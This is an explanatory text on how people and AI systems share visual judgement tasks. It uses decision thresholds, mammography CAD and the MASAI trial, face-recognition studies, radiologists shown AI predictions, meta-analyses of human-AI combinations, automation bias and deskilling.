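All these calculations need a loss for each kind of error, which average accuracy doesn't include because it counts every error equally. Suppose that failing to blur a face is a loss of 50, blurring a patch of wall is a loss of 5, and a check by a perfect checker is a loss of 1. If a patch has a probability *p* of being a face, the average loss is 50*p* from leaving it alone and 5(1 − *p*) from blurring it. Leaving it alone has a lower average loss than a check when *p* is below 2%, and blurring does when *p* is above 80%, so a person should check everything in between. If there are no checkers, the program should blur any patch with more than about a 9% chance of being a face. This threshold is low because missing a face is worse than blurring a wall, and Google set a low threshold in Street View for the same reason.

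The organisation that sets these costs often isn't the one harmed by the errors. If Google misses a face, it may get a complaint, but the passer-by loses some privacy. A company that counts an error as 5 when the harm to somebody else is 50 will set its threshold at 78% instead of 96%, and the system will appear to work well in the company's own accounts. Errors can also fall mainly on one group, as they did on darker-skinned women in *Gender Shades*, and a designer who uses the average error rate in the rule will then underestimate the harm to that group.

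An error also does less harm if someone notices it in time to undo it. A photographer who sees the camera's brackets around a lamp can refocus, but nobody can undo a collision. Suppose three-quarters of errors are noticed and corrected, with a loss of 2 each, while the rest cause a loss of 50 each. The average loss per error is then 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 50 = 14, and the threshold falls from 96% to about 91%. The share of errors that are noticed is hard to measure, because unnoticed errors don't get counted.

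A designer can estimate the missing errors by sending people a random sample of the cases that the rule would otherwise leave to the machine because it is confident. In the example where the machine reported 99% confidence but was right only 95% of the time, a sample of 500 would contain about 25 errors instead of the expected five. If a sample that size contained no errors, the designer could be 95% confident that the true error rate was below about 0.6%.

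The exercise is worth repeating when the software is updated, since a new version may be worse at some kinds of object even if it is better on average. It is also worth repeating when images come from a new source, such as another hospital. The human error rate needs measuring again too, using the cases that people actually receive. A typist who misreads 2% of ordinary mail may misread 10% of the envelopes that the software could not read reliably. Referral then costs 6 instead of 2, and the threshold should be 88%. A designer who kept the old threshold would pay people to read envelopes that would be cheaper to leave to the machine.

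## What happened when people and machines shared a visual task?

The rules for referral treat a person's error rate as something a designer can measure in advance, but that rate may change once the person can see the machine's answer. Breast screening provides unusually good evidence on this because hospitals have shared the task with software twice, about twenty years apart, with very different results.

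A screening mammogram is an X-ray of the breasts of a woman with no symptoms. Only about five in every thousand of these women have cancer, so radiologists spend most of their time looking at healthy breasts. Radiologists call the share of cancers they find *sensitivity*, also known as recall, and the share of healthy women they correctly clear *specificity*.

### Marks on the mammogram

In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration approved *computer-aided detection* (CAD), software that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram for the radiologist to look at again. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised its payments for CAD in 2002. By 2008 radiologists were using it on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

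Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and colleagues published a study of CAD in everyday practice in 2007. It covered 222,135 women, who had 429,345 mammograms at 43 centres in three states between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the centres adopted CAD during those years, which allowed a comparison of their results before and after:

| | Before CAD | With CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
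| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Women called back for more tests | 10.1% | 13.2% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |

After seven centres adopted computer-aided detection (CAD), their radiologists called back 31 more women per 1,000, and biopsies rose by a fifth, but the number of cancers found hardly changed. Sensitivity rose, though that could easily be luck, since only 156 of the mammograms read with CAD came from women with cancer. The centres had also chosen to adopt the software, and something else may have changed there at the same time.

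Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, tested whether early software, film and radiologists' inexperience with CAD could explain the earlier results. They studied 323,973 women who had digital mammograms between 2003 and 2009. The 271 radiologists read 495,818 mammograms with CAD and 129,807 without it. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, specificity was 91.6% and 91.4%, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software made no difference.

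More worryingly, the 107 radiologists who sometimes used CAD found 89.6% of cancers without it and only 83.3% with it. Lehman and colleagues advised caution, because this was a subgroup and the radiologists had used CAD at some sites but not others. But other researchers had already reported that radiologists were less likely to act on a visible growth if the software hadn't marked it.

In 2008, a group led by Gromet reported that CAD raised a single reader's sensitivity with only a small increase in callbacks, according to AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*. But a 2011 follow-up to Fenton's work, cited in *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*, again found more callbacks and no gain in sensitivity.

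### Why thousands of false marks did not help

Lehman and colleagues calculated that, even on the most optimistic view, CAD would point out one cancer per 1,000 women that the radiologist would otherwise have missed. For each such cancer, the radiologist would have to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks.

A radiologist who correctly dismisses 99% of 3,000 false marks still acts on 30 of them. If each is on a different woman, they lead to 30 unnecessary callbacks per 1,000 women, which is about the increase that Fenton's group measured. To avoid those callbacks, the radiologist would have to dismiss marks even more readily, and would then probably dismiss the one useful mark too, because it is on a cancer faint enough for the radiologist to have missed it.

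A small laboratory study, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, suggests how CAD's marks affected readers. Nineteen radiologists read old mammograms from 120 women, 31 of whom had developed cancer after a radiologist passed the scan as clear. With CAD, they flagged 42.1% of the cancers instead of 32.2%, but also 23.9% of the healthy cases instead of 16.9%. If the radiologists' suspicion follows a bell curve for each group of women, the centres of the two curves were 0.50 standard deviations apart without the marks and 0.51 with them. The readers had lowered their threshold for calling a woman back, but were hardly any better at telling who had cancer.

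Marks can work well when what they point to is common. In colonoscopy, software can mark possible adenomas, growths that may turn into bowel cancer, on live video from inside the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial of 685 patients in which doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients with the software's help and 40.4% without it. In a second trial, with 1,058 patients, the share rose from 20.3% to 29.1%. A mark is much more likely to be right when a third or half of patients have an adenoma than when five women in a thousand have a cancer. The doctor holding the camera can also take a closer look at once.

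### Letting the software decide who reads

European screening programmes commonly have two radiologists read every mammogram, so software can save work by replacing some of the readings. The Swedish MASAI trial tested this on 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. Researchers randomly assigned half of them to the usual two readings. For the other half, a convolutional neural network first scored each woman's scan for risk. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist read the scans with low or intermediate scores and two read those with high scores. The software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists, as CAD had done.

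| | Two radiologists | Radiologists with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Cancers appearing between screenings, per 1,000 | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44.2%. For 100 women who would each have had two readings, that reduces the total from 200 readings to about 112, enough for one reading each and a second for about 12 women.

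The first row comes from Sánchez's summary of the trial's detection results. The others come from the final analysis, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They counted *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next screening, or within two years if there is no next one. These misses matter most to patients, and no one can count them on the day of the scan.

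The trial's designers had decided beforehand that the AI arrangement would pass if they could rule out a rise of 20% or more in interval cancers. Interval cancers fell by 12%, with a 95% range from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The arrangement therefore passed narrowly, and the fall may be due to chance.

Radiologists with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers, therefore, probably would not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Some would have been found at that screening, when they might have been harder to treat. Others might never have harmed the woman. Finding those is called overdiagnosis, and it leads to unnecessary treatment. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* interprets the extra detections favourably because most of these cancers were small, invasive and had not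 spread to the lymph nodes. But Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths.

AJMC (2026) lists other limits. The trial took place in one country, covered one round of screening and did not record ethnicity, and less experienced radiologists might get different results. Studies elsewhere had results in the same direction, though they were not randomized. The European position paper cites two in which detection rose by 17% and 18%, and in the first, reading work also fell by 34%.

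### The software or the division of work?

The software and the division of work both changed between the American studies and the Swedish trial, so comparing those studies can't separate the two effects. An English trial helps because it combined the older kind of software with a division of work closer to the Swedish one. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) compared reading by two radiologists with reading by one radiologist using CAD, and most of the 31,057 women had their mammograms read both ways. Two radiologists found 199 of 227 cancers, and one radiologist with CAD found 198. The callback rate was slightly higher with CAD, at 3.9% against 3.4%.

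| | Usual reading | Reading with software | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, old software | Usually one radiologist | One, with marks | No more cancers found |
| England, old software | Two | One, with marks | As many cancers, half the readings |
| Sweden, new software | Two | One or two, with marks | More cancers, 44% fewer readings |

Old software could therefore save as much reading as new software did, if a programme used it to replace a second radiologist. The trial doesn't prove that the software's marks helped, because it didn't test one radiologist reading without CAD, who might have done nearly as well.

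Better software is a more likely explanation for the extra cancers found in Sweden than the division of work, since England divided the work similarly and found no more cancers than before. Another study, ScreenTrustCAD, supports this. Two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result, and any scan that the AI scored above a set level went to a panel discussion even if both radiologists had cleared it. The study found that this worked better than conventional reading, although the AI did not sort the scans or influence the first two readers.

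The new division of work also depended on the new software. In the laboratory study of 19 radiologists, the old software marked 82% of the healthy cases. A screening programme that gave a second reading to every woman whose images it marked would have saved very little work. So between England and Sweden, the software probably changed more than the division of work, while the United States and Sweden differed greatly in both.

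No trial has properly separated the effect of the software's marks from the effect of its sorting. That would take one group whose radiologists get only the new software's marks and another in which the software only sorts. The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity* describes how the software did both in MASAI. The trials also differ in country, decade and kind of image, and American radiologists called back about five times as many women as Swedish radiologists did.

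### Averaging two opinions about a face

In ScreenTrustCAD, the radiologists saw the machine's assessment only after forming their own. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018), the human participants never saw the machine's assessment.

Phillips and colleagues showed 184 people 20 pairs of photographs and asked whether each pair showed the same person. Answers ranged from +3 (strong support for the same person) to −3 (strong support for different people). Most participants had three months and could use their own tools, while students took the test in one sitting. Four neural networks from 2015 to 2017 scored the same pairs. The researchers compared the people and the networks by AUC, which here is the chance that a random same-person pair gets a higher rating than a random different-person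 pair.

| | Median AUC |
|---|---|
| 31 students | 0.68 |
| 53 fingerprint examiners | 0.76 |
| 13 "super-recognisers", untrained people with a talent for faces | 0.83 |
| 30 facial reviewers, trained for quicker comparisons | 0.87 |
| 57 forensic facial examiners | 0.93 |
| Best algorithm | 0.96 |
| One examiner averaged with the best algorithm | 1.00 |

The researchers combined each examiner with an algorithm by converting the algorithm's scores to the human scale and averaging the two scores for each pair of photographs. More than half of these combinations scored every same-person pair above every different-person pair. Averaging the scores of two examiners was less accurate, and it took four examiners to reach the same median accuracy.

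The likely reason is that people and algorithms make different mistakes, while two examiners are more likely to be misled by the same resemblance. If an examiner gives a pair +2 and the algorithm wrongly gives the equivalent of −1, the average is still positive. But averaging only helps if the algorithm is good enough. Combining an examiner's ratings with those of the 2015 algorithm, which was only about as accurate as a student, didn't help.

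Twelve of the pairs showed the same person and eight showed different people, so there were 96 ways to compare a same-person pair with a different-person pair. An AUC of 0.96 means that about four of these comparisons were in the wrong order, and a perfect score on only 20 pairs doesn't show that the combination never errs. Phillips and colleagues had also picked pairs that were hard for people and for older algorithms, so the figures don't apply to ordinary photographs. Individuals varied widely, with some examiners scoring below the median student and 35% of examiners beating the best algorithm.

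The same approach works outside vision. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of written cases, in which groups that combined people and AI models beat groups of only people or only models.

### Radiologists who could see the prediction

In most real arrangements, the person looks at the machine's answer and then decides, rather than averaging it with their own. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works with 227 professional radiologists and chest X-rays from 324 patients. Each radiologist read some X-rays with no other information, some with an AI's estimated probability for each condition, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. The researchers judged the answers against the average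 opinion of five experienced chest specialists. That opinion could be wrong, but many chest conditions have no better test.

Geoffrey Hinton, who helped build the 2012 Toronto network, predicted in 2016 that deep learning would overtake radiologists within five years. On these X-rays, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, without access to the clinical history.

Yet showing radiologists the AI's predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, even though their estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's. The predictions improved accuracy when they indicated with confidence that a condition was absent, and reduced it when they were uncertain. They also helped radiologists who would otherwise have been uncertain, but made those who would have been confident that nothing was wrong less accurate. These effects cancelled out. The clinical history, by contrast, brought the radiologists'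 estimates 4% closer to the specialists' standard.

Agarwal and colleagues traced the problem to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's opinion too little weight relative to their own, which alone would only have reduced the benefit. The more harmful mistake was treating the two opinions as independent, although both came partly from the same X-ray.

Imagine a condition that half of patients have. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance at 70%, and the AI also says 70%. If the two had used separate evidence, the odds would multiply:

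(0.7 ÷ 0.3) × (0.7 ÷ 0.3) = 5.4, or a probability of 84%.

But if both estimates were based on the same shadow, the AI has added no information and the right estimate is still 70%. A radiologist who moves to 84% has counted the shadow twice. An uncertain AI can do harm this way even when its own probability is accurate.

The best arrangement Agarwal and colleagues found gave most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who didn't see its prediction, and few to radiologists with AI advice. Sun and colleagues, in their work on learning to defer, reached almost the opposite conclusion, apparently with the same 324 patients. Agarwal's main analysis covered only two conditions and sorted cases by the AI's prediction, not by condition. It is still the safer guide to how a real radiologist would perform, because Sun and colleagues pooled their readers into one.

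### When the pair beats the better partner

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, 2024) collected 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each difference as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

People working with AI performed better than people alone, by an effect size of 0.64, but worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23. On average, an organisation that cared only about the measured performance should have used only the stronger of the two.

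The average hides a large split. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Two tasks from a single research group, with the same design and the same AI accuracy, show the pattern:

| | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

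Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. A person who can barely spot a fake review can't tell which of the AI's verdicts are wrong, so they are mostly wrong to overrule it. This is plausible, but the experiments didn't test it directly. The comparison is also slightly biased against the combinations, because it measures them against whichever partner scored higher, and the higher score is more likely to have been raised by chance.

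In more than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, a person received the AI's advice and made the final decision. Only three of the experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. In those three, the combination slightly outperformed the better partner alone, but the gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The meta-analysis therefore mostly measures the effect of giving people advice, and provides little evidence about sorting cases as MASAI did.

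In a September 2026 reply, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues blamed the design of the experiments. They reviewed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only ten gave participants in any condition feedback on whether their answers were right. Without such feedback, participants have little way to learn when the AI is reliable. The typical participant did 30 trials in one session with no practice.

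When participants got both feedback and an explanation of the AI's answers, the person and AI together tended to beat the better of the two working alone, by about 0.3. That figure comes from 24 results, and its range of uncertainty includes zero. With explanations but no feedback, the combinations fell short by 0.31. None of the experiments had assigned feedback at random, so those that offered it may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues acknowledge this and ask for experiments that deliberately vary feedback.

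Better AI has not removed the gap so far. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 420 papers, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the smaller set of results that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35. In an exploratory analysis, arrangements that divided the labour did better than those that didn't, which fits the mammography trials. The studies cover many kinds of work besides vision, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage.

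### Following a machine that is wrong

Agarwal's radiologists gave the AI too little weight, but people can also give a machine too much, which psychologists call *automation bias*, or over-reliance. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Their accuracy was normally about 80%, but fell to between 20% and 45% when the suggestion was wrong. Wrong suggestions also made experienced radiologists less accurate, but by a smaller amount.

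A calculation with partly invented figures shows how over-reliance can produce the pattern in the meta-analyses. A radiologist is right on 80% of cases alone, 95% when the AI's advice is right and 30% when it is wrong. If the AI is right on 90% of cases, the radiologist with AI gets

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 30% = 88.5%.

A radiologist who sees the AI's advice is much more accurate than one working alone, but slightly less accurate than the AI alone. Out of 1,000 cases, the AI gets 100 wrong. A radiologist who hadn't seen its advice would get about 80 of those right, assuming they are no harder than other cases, but one who has seen it gets only 30 right. An employer therefore can't rely on the radiologist to catch most of the AI's errors, even though the advice improves the radiologist's overall accuracy.

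Warning people about the danger may not be enough. Sánchez cites a trial in which wrong advice misled doctors who had training in how AI works. Better machines can make the problem worse. In a 2022 hiring experiment, also described in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, recruiters with a high-quality AI read applications less carefully and performed worse than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect.

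Rare errors are especially hard to watch for. If five women in 1,000 have breast cancer and the software misses one in five of those cancers, it misses one per 1,000 women screened. A radiologist who reads 200 women's scans a week will meet such a case about once every five weeks. If the radiologist misses it too, nobody will know until the woman develops symptoms or has her next screening, perhaps two years later. Radiologists therefore rarely get the quick feedback that Berger and colleagues recommend.

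The MASAI trial's results are somewhat reassuring. Readers who worked alone mostly read scans that the software had rated as low or intermediate risk, and those ratings could have led them to look less carefully. If they did, the harm wasn't enough to push interval cancers above the trial's limit.

People may also lose the skill they need to work without the machine. In one study that Sánchez reviews, doctors who had begun to use AI routinely in colonoscopy found adenomas in 22.4% of patients when they worked without it, compared with 28.4% before AI was introduced. This was a single before-and-after study, and the patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed. If the loss is real, it would appear only when the software was off, and it is about as large as the gain from AI in some trials.
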